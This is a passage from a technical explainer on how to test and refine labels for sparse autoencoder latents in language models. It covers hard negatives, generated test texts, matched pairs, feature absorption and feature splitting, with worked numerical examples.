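Another easy measure is to have a judge mark down labels that sound broad. The judge in *SAEVerbalizer* reads a label alongside texts that activate the latent, with the most active words marked. It is told not to reward labels that describe only the topic of the whole sentence, and to be conservative about vague ones such as "things", "terms" and "important words". This should catch the vaguest labels but miss "France or French", which isn't vague and fits nearly all the activating texts.

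### Silent texts that resemble the activating ones

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi choose silent sentences, which don't activate the latent, by their similarity to activating ones instead of at random. They report that these sentences refute labels more effectively and expose biases in existing labelling methods. A labeller can find similar sentences with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. For each activating text, the labeller takes the silent texts with the nearest vectors.

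To show that a label is too broad, a text has to fit the label without activating the latent. The non-activating texts most similar to a passage about trams in Lyon could well be about trams in Geneva or Brussels. Both "French cities" and "France or French" exclude Geneva and Brussels, so those texts can't show which label is better. EleutherAI mentions searching from an embedding of the label itself, which for "France or French" should find texts about French cheese, grammar and elections. Searching from the activating texts is more useful when a label may be too broad in a way nobody has thought of, such as "cities" for a latent that doesn't activate on Geneva.

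Besides splitting labels into components, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi have the explainer refine them over several rounds, with the attempts forming a tree. They find that both changes improve the labels. Splitting should also make hard negatives more informative, because a text that doesn't activate the latent can count against one component without counting against the others. If a latent responds to French cities and to knitting patterns, a text about French cheese that doesn't activate it is evidence against labelling the first component "France", but not against the knitting component.

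A label's score on hard negatives depends on how hard the negatives are, and it is not an estimate of the label's precision. "French cities" scores 0.969 against all the silent snippets about France. Against only the 20 silent snippets about French cities, it would reject none and score 0.475, although no better label is available. The score therefore has no fixed passing mark and is most useful for comparing candidate labels for one latent on the same set of texts.

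Hard negatives can also come from the dictionary itself. EleutherAI finds latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity to that of the latent being tested, and uses the texts that activate them as negatives. The idea comes from feature splitting. If a larger dictionary has split a broad "France" latent into latents for cities, food and grammar, the three may well have similar decoder directions. Texts that activate the food latent can then test whether the label "France" is too broad for the cities latent. This method needs no embedding model, and it finds distinctions present in the dictionary, including ones a person might not have thought of.

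Neighbouring latents often fire on the same texts as the latent under test, and these shared texts can't serve as negatives. A guide to the restaurants of Lyon, for example, might activate both the cities latent and the food latent. The labeller therefore has to keep only texts on which the neighbour fires and the latent under test does not. EleutherAI's method didn't fully account for this overlap, and the group left its results for neighbours out of its main comparison.

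Two latents can also have high cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of several models, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in activations lies along a single direction. In each of the ten dictionaries studied, between 38 and 106 latents, about 1 per cent of those in use, point partly along this direction and together reconstruct it. If two latents each have a squared cosine of 0.3 with the direction and point the same way along it, the direction alone adds 0.3 to their cosine similarity. They could look like neighbours even if one responded to cities and the other to semicolons. Removing the shared direction from both decoder vectors before comparing them solves the problem. Few latents need this correction, but they include many of the latents that harm the model's predictions most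 when switched off, so researchers are likely to look at them.

### Texts written from the label

The labeller can also ask a language model to write texts that fit the label, rather than searching a corpus for them, and count how many activate the latent. This comes closer than detection to measuring label precision, because the texts are a sample of what the label covers. It also takes few texts. If ten texts were sampled at random from the snippets each label covers, about nine of the "French cities" texts would activate the latent, compared with about one of the "France or French" texts.

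EleutherAI asked a model to write ten texts for each of 300 labels from a GPT-2 dictionary. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the latent. The group suggests that the model may be bad at writing such texts, or that the label may leave out a context required for the latent to activate, and so be too broad. The latent may also fail to activate on texts where it should. A test that does not use the label can help distinguish these cases.

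The written texts are not a random sample, however. He and colleagues prompt the writer for five sentences with high activation and five with low activation. They instruct the writer to choose high-activation sentences that are sure to work, which need not include every group the label mentions. A writer following these instructions for "France or French" might well produce five sentences about Paris. All five would activate the latent, and the label would appear to have perfect precision. EleutherAI describes the same problem with the "stop" latent, where a writer might produce only sentences with "don't stop" and never test "stop" after "won't".

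Asking for varied test phrases reduces this risk. The forum post *exploring decomposability of sae features* describes a procedure for latents from layer 20 of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. ChatGPT divides each latent's concept into five parts and writes three phrases for each part that should activate the latent. For "France or French", the parts might be cities, food, language, politics and history. If only the three phrases about cities activate the latent, the labeller learns that the label is too broad and which part of it to keep.

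The five low-activation sentences requested in He and colleagues' prompt can show that a label is too narrow or wrong, but not that it is too broad. A writer can satisfy the request with sentences about football, which every candidate label excludes. If the latent fires on one of them, the label has missed something. To test for breadth, the writer needs sentences that fit the label but are not its most obvious examples.

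### Changing one thing at a time

Texts from a corpus or a language model differ in many ways, so it can be hard to tell which difference stopped the latent from firing. A matched pair reduces this problem by changing only the supposed trigger. If the latent fires on "the train from Lyon was late" but not on "the train from Normandy was late", the label "France or French" may be too broad, because it fits both sentences. If the latent fires on both, "French cities" is too narrow. One pair is weak evidence, since the latent may respond unusually to Normandy, but a labeller can write twenty such pairs in a few minutes.

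EleutherAI proposed two ways to make pairs automatically but didn't test either. A program could replace the activating words with synonyms on which the latent doesn't fire, to see whether the label is precise enough to distinguish the words from their synonyms. Or it could keep the activating words and have a fill-in-the-blank model rewrite the context, to see whether the label relies too much on the context.

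It did test a more drastic change of context, which separates a word from its meaning. The researchers picked latents for which at most twenty different tokens made up the top 80 per cent of activations. For each of those tokens, they created two nonsense texts, each combining the token with 19 others drawn at random from the vocabulary, and recorded the share of these texts on which the latent fired. In a sample of 1,000 latents from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2, a substantial portion of those in the earlier layers still fired on the nonsense.

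If a latent fires on "Paris" in scrambled text, the label "text about Paris" is misleading, because the latent responds to the word even when the text isn't about anything. The label would also be too broad if the latent didn't fire on passages that describe the city without naming it. Scrambling can't reveal that, so the labeller should also try "the French capital" or "the city on the Seine". A latent that doesn't fire on the scrambled text needs some kind of context, but the test doesn't show which kind. For example, it would give the same result for a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" and one that fires on "stop" in road-safety advice.

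### The supposed reasoning latents

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues combined matched pairs with written counterexamples to test supposed reasoning latents. These candidates had already passed the kind of comparison that can be made with random silent texts. The researchers took 1,000 texts from each of three sources: worked mathematics problems, reasoned answers to general questions, and ordinary text. They ranked every latent by Cohen's d, the difference between its average activation on reasoning and on ordinary text, divided by the standard deviation.

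Each pair consisted of ordinary text with and without some of the latent's most activating tokens. The researchers put three of these tokens at the start of a text, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. They also tried inserting short phrases, or a token together with the words that usually precede it. They classified each latent by the largest effect from any of these methods on its average activation. The table shows how the 100 candidates divided in the two most different cases, both from layer 22 on the mathematics problems.

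| Effect of inserting the tokens | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d at least 0.8) | 23 | 63 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6 | 9 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 16 | 18 |
| Negligible | 55 | 10 |

The headline range of 45 to 90 per cent includes small effects. If only large effects are counted, the range is 23 to 66 per cent across the 14 combinations of layer and dataset for the three main models. An effect size also doesn't show whether the latent became as active as it is on real reasoning. For many candidates, the result therefore shows that a few words have some influence on the latent, but not that the latent detects only those words.

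The counterexamples had to meet a stricter standard. The researchers gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro a latent's top tokens and some of the reasoning texts that activated it, and asked for a hypothesis about the real trigger. Gemini then wrote texts that matched the hypothesis but contained no reasoning. Such a text counted only if the latent's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. One example is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". A paraphrase of real reasoning counted only if the activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had found three counterexamples of each kind.

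This feedback probably matters, because EleutherAI judged in 2024 that language models were not good at writing texts that almost contain a concept. A model that learns after each round whether its text worked can try again if it didn't.

Only the paraphrases that don't activate a latent show that the label "reasoning" is too broad, because they lower the label's precision. Texts that activate the latent without containing reasoning, like the one about the coffee machine, lower its recall. None of the 248 latents passed, and for 236 of them Gemini reported high confidence that something other than reasoning explained the activations.

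Three counterexamples of each kind show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. A persistent search can find plenty of exceptions even to a label with a precision of 0.9. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues does not activate on some instances of the prefix "al-", so it might also fail on silent examples, even though it would be hard to find text in another script that activated it strongly. To judge how damaging the result is, we would want to know how many latents with uncontroversial labels pass the same search. Also, the same language model proposed the hypotheses, wrote the texts and gave the verdicts.

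Ma, Liang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such latents. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v + b·g

where v is a fixed direction for a cue that reasoning texts share, such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector for everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another, spread over m further directions. They assume that the dictionary contains all of these directions, at right angles to one another, so that without a sparsity penalty it could reconstruct h perfectly. With the penalty λ, the best code reduces every coordinate by λ/2 and sets to zero those that were smaller than that. The cue is in a single coordinate and mostly survives. The rest consists of many small coordinates, and the expected share of its squared length that survives is at most

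2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Take a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and m = 100. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75, and no more than 1.4 per cent of the squared length of everything else survives.

This simplified model covers only one step and leaves out how an autoencoder learns its directions. Still, it suggests that a labeller should be especially suspicious of an abstract label when a stock phrase would describe the latent equally well. The experiments also don't settle whether the model represents reasoning in some other way. The researchers note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that a single latent could mix the cue with some aspect of the reasoning.

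### Labels shared by several latents

A different sign of breadth appears when many latents have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand for a project called Sparse Feature Circuits. The experts had used only 235 different labels. Some 82.1 per cent of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 of them had the label "plural nouns". (The counts for the two models, 470 latents from Gemma 2 2B and 277 from Pythia 70M, add up to 25 more than the total, and McCann mentions only one duplicate.)

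McCann also measures how far a label narrows down which latent it belongs to. Picking one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits of information. The label supplies 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

Detection scoring can't show whether a label also fits other latents, because it tests each label against one latent at a time. If two latents fire on exactly the same test texts and have the same label, they get the same score, and that score doesn't show that the other latent exists. McCann expects explainers to move towards labels that are true of a whole group of latents when high scores are the goal.

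Whether a shared label is too broad depends on how often the latents that share it fire together. Their label precisions add up to the average number of them that fire on a text the label covers. Suppose ten latents in one dictionary have the label "plural nouns", and a text with a plural noun activates two of them on average. Their average label precision is then 0.2, and most of the ten labels must be too broad. If all ten fire on every such text, each label has a precision of 1, so the dictionary is repetitive but the labels are not too broad. If a program can detect what the label describes, such as Arabic script, a labeller can compute this sum without a scorer.

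The count of 101 "plural nouns" latents in McCann's data is limited evidence that the label is too broad, because the latents come from 18 places across two language models. Each place has its own dictionary, and a model may well represent plural nouns at many layers. Of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann acknowledges that some of this repetition may reflect how the model works rather than a fault in the labels.

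The sample is probably unusual too. The 15 most common labels account for 326 of the 722 latents, and all 15 concern nouns, verbs or pronouns, such as "promotes singular verbs", "plural subjects" and "she". The project's aim was to trace which latents take part in particular tasks, and judging by these labels, the tasks seem to have included making a verb agree with its subject. Latents chosen for their part in the same grammatical task will tend to get the same labels, so a random sample from a dictionary might show much less sharing. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more than experts' labels, but hasn't measured them.

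To find out whether a label distinguishes its latent from similar ones, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For a latent f with label E, take the k other latents whose activating texts overlap most with those of f, and call this set D. For each latent g in D, draw pairs of texts in which t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f. A judge J reads the label and estimates the probability that f fires on each text. The score is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order, averaged over the k neighbours:

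S(f, E) = (1/k) Σ P[ J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E) ], summed over g in D

Suppose f is the French-cities latent and g fires on French food. A typical pair is a text about the trams in Lyon and one about Camembert. With the label "French cities", the judge gives the Lyon text a higher probability. The label "France or French" fits both texts equally well, so the score for this neighbour should be about 0.5. This requires counting ties as half, because the formula as written gives a score of zero when the judge assigns both texts the same probability.

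The method is like using decoder neighbours as hard negatives, except that it finds the neighbours by the texts they fire on. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that it takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann hasn't tried the method on real labels, and it could run into at least two difficulties. If a neighbour g fires only on Paris and f fires on every French city, no text activates g without f, so the labeller can't form any pairs. And if the neighbours come from other layers, g may respond to the same thing as f. Their remaining differences would then be mostly noise, and a correct label would score about 0.5. Taking the neighbours from the same dictionary mostly avoids the second problem.

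McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide the detection score by the number of latents that share the label. This is hard to defend, because a detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall below 0.01 even for a latent that fires on every plural noun and nothing else. A mediocre label used once, with a score of 0.6, would rank above an excellent label used twice, whose score would fall from 0.95 to 0.475. The correction also counts only identical wording, so an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural".

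The experts' notes are better evidence that some of these labels are too broad. The experts added notes to 70 of the latents, and 39 of those notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". According to the notes, one latent labelled "plural nouns" is restricted to algebra, another is restricted to scientific contexts, and a third works in multiple languages. Moving the restriction from the note into the label, as in "plural nouns in algebra", would correct the label's breadth and distinguish the latent from the others.

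## Latents that skip part of the category they seem to track

Adding "in algebra" to "plural nouns" works because the texts the latent fires on form a smaller category that has a name. Some labels can't be fixed this way. For example, a latent may fire on nearly every word that begins with S but not on "short". The label "words that begin with S" is then too broad, but no narrower everyday phrase covers the other S words and excludes "short".

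In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced gaps like this to the pressure for sparsity during training. In the effect they call absorption, a specific latent fires instead of a general one and takes over the general latent's part of the reconstruction.

### Why training favours a gap

Suppose a language model represents "begins with S" by a direction f₁ and the word "short" by a direction f₂, both of length 1 and at right angles. An ordinary S word produces the activation vector f₁. The word "short" produces f₁ + f₂, because it also begins with S. Two latents can reconstruct both vectors perfectly in two ways.

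| Solution | General latent fires on | General latent adds | Specific latent fires on | Specific latent adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Every S word | f₁ | "short" | f₂ |
| Absorbed | Every S word except "short" | f₁ | "short" | f₁ + f₂ |

In an example with 1,000 tokens, 100 begin with S and 10 of those are "short". In the separate solution, the general latent is active on all 100 and the specific latent on 10, for a total of 110 activations. In the absorbed solution, the general latent skips "short", so the counts are 90 and 10, for a total of 100. Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so a penalty on activations favours the absorbed one.

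Chanin and colleagues prove this for every mixture of the two. Let δ run from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbed). The general latent's encoder reads f₁ − δf₂, and the specific latent's decoder adds f₂ + δf₁. On "short", the general latent's activation is 1 − δ and the specific latent's is 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

whatever the value of δ. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only f₁ is, the average penalty is proportional to

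p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The total activation falls as δ rises and is lowest at full absorption. The proof lets decoder directions have any length. If training fixes their length at 1, the specific latent must fire at √2 on "short", and the total activation in the example is 104 instead of 100, which is still less than the 110 without absorption. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another latent, which reduces the reconstruction error.

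The researchers also trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with four features. When the features appeared independently, it learned one latent for each. When a specific feature could appear only alongside a general one, the general latent didn't fire when the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder combined the two directions. In a variant where the general feature varied in strength, the general latent sometimes still fired weakly in these cases, at 0.22 compared with 1.00 when the general feature appeared alone. Whether a labeller sees this partial absorption as a gap depends on the threshold for firing.

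Training doesn't always find the solution with the lowest loss, however. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, usually with some features nested inside others. None recovered all the features, and none learned a latent that merged two of them by a strict criterion. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their density of active features was about 10 to 28 times the true density. The proof explains why absorption would lower the loss, but only experiments on language models can show that it happens.

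### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues used a task in which each token's spelling determines the right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by worked examples, and recorded its activations at the word ("dog" here). For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, and tested it on a held-out fifth of the tokens. The probe shows that the model represents the letter, and it also gives a direction for that letter. They then searched dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

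No dictionary's latents did as well as the probes. In dictionaries with few active latents per token, the chosen latents seldom fired on words with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one. A label such as "begins with S" was therefore too broad, with high recall but low precision as a prediction of when the latent fired. In dictionaries with many active latents per token, the chosen latents missed fewer words with the right letter but fired more often on words with the wrong one. The average F1 was best at about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, although the best number differed between letters.

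In layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector of initial S and has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires on it instead, and on variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "begins with S" direction.

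To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers switched off one latent at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on "short". When they removed the letter direction from that latent before switching it off, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the letter from the component that latent 1085 had absorbed, not from the rest of the latent.

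They count such cases automatically with an absorption rate. For each letter, they find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fire. They then estimate the effect of switching off each of the remaining latents. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second-largest by at least 1.0. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

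The absorption rate rose as dictionaries became wider and as fewer latents were active per token. Absorption also appeared in dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, including TopK ones. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting size or sparsity probably won't eliminate it. They consider their rate an underestimate because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved information about the letter to a later token.

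SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, drops the switching-off step and directly measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example: if the main latent misses three of ten cases and other latents cover all three, the score is 30 per cent. Scores from the two methods aren't interchangeable. Rates for first letters also don't show how often a "French cities" latent will skip a city, although *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has extended the letter test to families of concepts.

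### When a family collapses into one latent

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when absorption becomes the cheaper option, but they use the word for a different outcome. In their version, a shared "fruit" direction replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Each member of the family has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is common to all of them, rᵢ belongs to one member, and α sets how much the members differ. If k members are present at once, separate latents cost λk in sparsity and leave no error. A single latent for v costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is at least as cheap when

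λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five. When only one member is present, using the shared latent alone never lowers the loss, because it saves no activations and adds error.

In simulations, the formula predicted the change to within 6 per cent in all 30 settings. Trained TopK autoencoders came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also tested real dictionaries for Pythia-160M, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They measured whether decoder directions matched a family's shared direction better than the directions of its individual members. The lower a family's estimated threshold, the more the match favoured the shared direction. The correlation, controlling for family size, was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. On new families, with the method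 fixed in advance, it was −0.61 and −0.91.

They had earlier registered a different test, which asked whether a family's words shared the same most active latent. The prediction required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They attribute this to the effect of family size on that measure, and they developed the successful test afterwards. The new families are fair evidence about how decoder directions are arranged, but a label has to describe when a latent fires, and the test closest to that question failed.

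Zhang and colleagues also state that their theorem doesn't predict the skipping that Chanin and colleagues found. Collapse and skipping call for different labels. If the fruit family has collapsed into one latent, "fruit" may be exactly the right label, and only the narrower latents are missing. If a pear latent has absorbed the fruit direction, the general latent skips pears, so "fruit" is too broad a label for it.

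### Finding gaps without a label

Most categories, unlike first letters, have no ready-made labels to check a latent against, but a test by Tian and colleagues can find gaps without them. For each latent, they searched 2 million tokens and collected 15 activating snippets: the ten strongest, and five sampled with weights that favoured strong activations. Each snippet ran from ten tokens before the activating token to ten after it. GPT-4.1-mini read the snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new ones that kept what the examples shared and varied where they varied. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new snippets on which it fires.

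In early trials, also giving the writer an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

The researchers sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 passed their filters. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. About 6 per cent of the latents that seemed easiest to label therefore failed to activate on at least half of the texts written to resemble their examples. Interpretability and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24, so a high interpretability score does little to rule out low sensitivity.

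To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, human judges compared 102 texts with activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents, they rated 79 per cent as indistinguishable from the examples, and only one seemed unrelated. The figure for the 24 texts that did activate their latents was 83 per cent, but with so few texts, a difference of four points means little. A reader of the examples therefore couldn't have predicted most of the failures, though they could still follow a rule that the examples don't reveal.

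A few of the failures may come from the test itself. Eight latents with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the new texts began with the words that should have activated the latent. A latent that needs some preceding text would not activate on these. A labeller who writes test sentences can avoid this by putting a few ordinary words before the trigger.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages exclude latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, and those that fired on fewer than 90 per cent of their own shortened snippets. This removed 51 per cent of latents at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger. The results therefore describe fairly common latents that need little context, which are a minority of a large dictionary.

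The trend held with other cut-offs and after correcting for how often latents fire. It also appeared in seven kinds of autoencoder from SAEBench, but filtering made it much weaker there. For Gemma 2 2B, the average fell from 0.918 with 4,000 latents to 0.875 with 16,000 before filtering, but only from 0.984 to 0.982 afterwards. Nearly all of the decline in these small dictionaries came from latents that the filter removes, some of which may only need longer snippets.

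Width may not be the direct cause either. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 at every combination of three widths and three values of k. They measured how often a latent that fired on a text still fired on a paraphrase. The table gives averages for the latents they call rare, which fire on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activation vectors.

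| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents allowed, k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Changing the width made almost no difference, but raising k made these latents less reliable. A small change in wording can push a latent near the TopK cut-off out of the top k. Of the activations closest to the cut-off, 94.1 per cent disappeared on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it.

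Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with higher sensitivity where more latents were active, as we would also expect from absorption. The studies differ in their models, dictionary sizes and test texts, and a paraphrase can remove wording that a latent legitimately tracks. Together, the findings suggest that gaps have more than one cause, so a labeller shouldn't attribute every gap in a wide dictionary to absorption.

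### Diagnosing a gap

The labeller should start with texts that fit the label but don't make the latent fire, and look for a property they share. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on tokens beginning with a lower-case l, and another that fires on those beginning with a capital L. Someone who had labelled the first "begins with L" would find that the tokens it missed all began with a capital, and could correct the label to "begins with a lower-case l". Any handful of texts will share something, so the labeller should test the property on pairs of texts that differ only in that property, and change the label only if the latent fires on the texts without the property and not on those with it.

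The next step is to look for another latent that fires exactly where the first one fails to. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, for instance, a second Arabic latent fires on some instances of "al-" that the Arabic-script latent misses. Such a match suggests absorption but doesn't prove it, because a latent for the word "short" would fire on "short" whether or not it had absorbed anything. To support the diagnosis, the labeller has to show that the second latent also adds the general latent's direction to the reconstruction.

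Searching for close decoder directions may miss the absorbing latent, because absorbing latents typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter probe. A better method is to measure each latent's contribution by multiplying its activation by the component of its decoder vector along the probe direction. If there is no probe, the general latent's decoder direction can be used instead. Absorption is a good explanation if the suspected latent contributes about as much on the texts where the general latent fails to fire as the general latent usually does elsewhere. If the model has a task that depends on the category, switching off the suspected latent during that task provides stronger evidence.

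Lists of latents that fire together are less useful here. In full absorption, the general and specific latents never fire together on the affected tokens, so such a list would omit the pair. It would also include unrelated latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) warns that looking for latents that fire whenever another does tends to pick out very frequent latents as parents of many unrelated ones.

Both checks succeed on "short". The silent texts share a word and another latent supplies the missing direction, so the labeller can name the exception and record latent 1085 as its likely cause. If both checks fail, an accurate entry would be something like "words that begin with S; silent on about a fifth of them, no pattern found". Several latents may be sharing the absorbed direction, or the latent may be falling just below the TopK cut-off on the silent texts, which a labeller with access to the encoder's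 scores can check.

### Whether to write "X except Y"

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for Paris and another for French cities. Of 210 snippets about French cities, 80 mention Paris. The second latent fires on none of those 80 and on 120 of the other 130. The label "French cities" has a precision of 120/210, or 0.57. Adding "except Paris" raises the precision to 120/130, or 0.92, without changing recall. "Provincial French cities" would also work here, but English has no similar phrase for French cities other than Paris, Nice and Toulouse.

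One defence of such labels is that the latent has this boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of examples, so the set that activates a latent is a concept whether or not human language has a name for it. In the worked example, the general latent's encoder reads f₁ − f₂ after full absorption, so both the rule and the exception are built into the encoder.

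Chanin and colleagues regard the same pattern as a defect. They consider a latent interpretable only if it behaves as its examples suggest, and a latent with a hidden exception does not. The language model makes no exception for "short", since it can name the word's first letter. The exception comes from how the dictionary divides up the activation, so "begins with S except short" describes the latent accurately but misdescribes what the model represents.

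Both points can stand, and the length of the list of exceptions is a reasonable guide to which matters more. If one or two exceptions explain most of the cases where the latent doesn't fire, they belong in the label. A rare exception such as "short" hardly changes the label's precision and could go in a note. If every new test adds to the list, the latent is a poor detector of the category, and adding more exceptions to the label would wrongly suggest that the list is complete. This matters most when someone wants to use the latent to watch for biased or deceptive behaviour, because it may miss a case that isn't on the list.

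The absorbing latent, 1085, needs a note too. "The word short" describes when it fires, but switching it off also removes the information that the word begins with S.

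## How the fitting label changes with the size of the dictionary

The latent that doesn't fire on "short" still fires on most words that begin with S. After feature splitting, the larger dictionary has no latent that broad. The old label is then too broad for each narrower latent, even though it fits nearly every text on which that latent fires.

### Base64, from one latent to many

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" after comparing dictionaries of different sizes. With 512 latents, one latent seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 latents, three base64 latents together fire on about the same tokens, and with 16,384 there are many more.

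Two of the three latents are easy to tell apart, because one activates more on letters and the other more on digits. They predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. The researchers attribute this to tokenization. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit.

The third latent had no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This suggested that the latent fires on base64 strings that encode text in ASCII, a standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation. To check, the researchers decoded its strongest examples. Four base64 characters stand for three ASCII characters, so decoding works only from the right starting point. For each example, they chose the stretch that gave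 the most printable characters. The third latent's examples contained readable text, while none of the strongest examples for the letter and digit latents did.

A labeller who hadn't decoded the strings would probably have called all three latents "base64". The usual tests would have accepted that label, because randomly chosen texts on which a latent doesn't fire hardly ever contain base64. Hard negatives would expose the problem for the third latent, which shouldn't fire on base64 strings that encode images. They wouldn't help much with the other two, because a random 40-character base64 string lacks a digit only about once in 900 times, so the letter latent and the digit latent will both fire somewhere in almost every string. Distinguishing "letters in base64" from "digits in base64" requires a test on individual tokens.

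In the 512-latent dictionary, by contrast, "base64" is a good label, and "letters in base64" would be too narrow.

### "The" in mathematical prose

Sometimes the finer latents differ in what they predict as well as in where they fire. The 512-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has a latent that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text and makes general mathematical nouns more likely as the next word. In the 16,384-latent dictionary, several latents each fire most strongly on "the" in text from a separate field and make that field's nouns more likely.

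| Dictionary size | Where the latent fires | Next words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | "the" in mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | "the" in machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | "the" in abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | "the" in writing on gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

An explainer given only the marked word and a few words before it could easily label all four latents "the in mathematical text". The predicted words show the difference, so they are worth checking whenever several latents in a dictionary seem to fit the same label. They can also correct a label that focuses too much on one word. The broad latent also fires on "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows, so "start of a noun phrase in mathematical text" describes it better than "the".

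Some latents in the smallest dictionary look too simple to be useful because they fire on every instance of a single token, such as the "P" at the start of a word that the model splits into several tokens. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many latents for "P", each of which fires in a different kind of context. The label "the token P" therefore fits the latent in the smallest dictionary but is too broad for those in the larger ones.

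Bricken and colleagues traced related latents across their three dictionaries and found that latents merge as well as split. A fine latent can therefore be related to several broader ones, so a labeller can't always name it by adding a qualification to a single broader latent's label.

### New latents and refined ones

Some latents in a larger dictionary have no broader counterpart in a smaller one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching to distinguish these latents from those that do. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

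Stitching adds the contribution of a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had this information, which is now counted twice. In that case, the latent and any closely related latents can replace the ones they duplicate. Such swaps almost always reduce the number of active latents.

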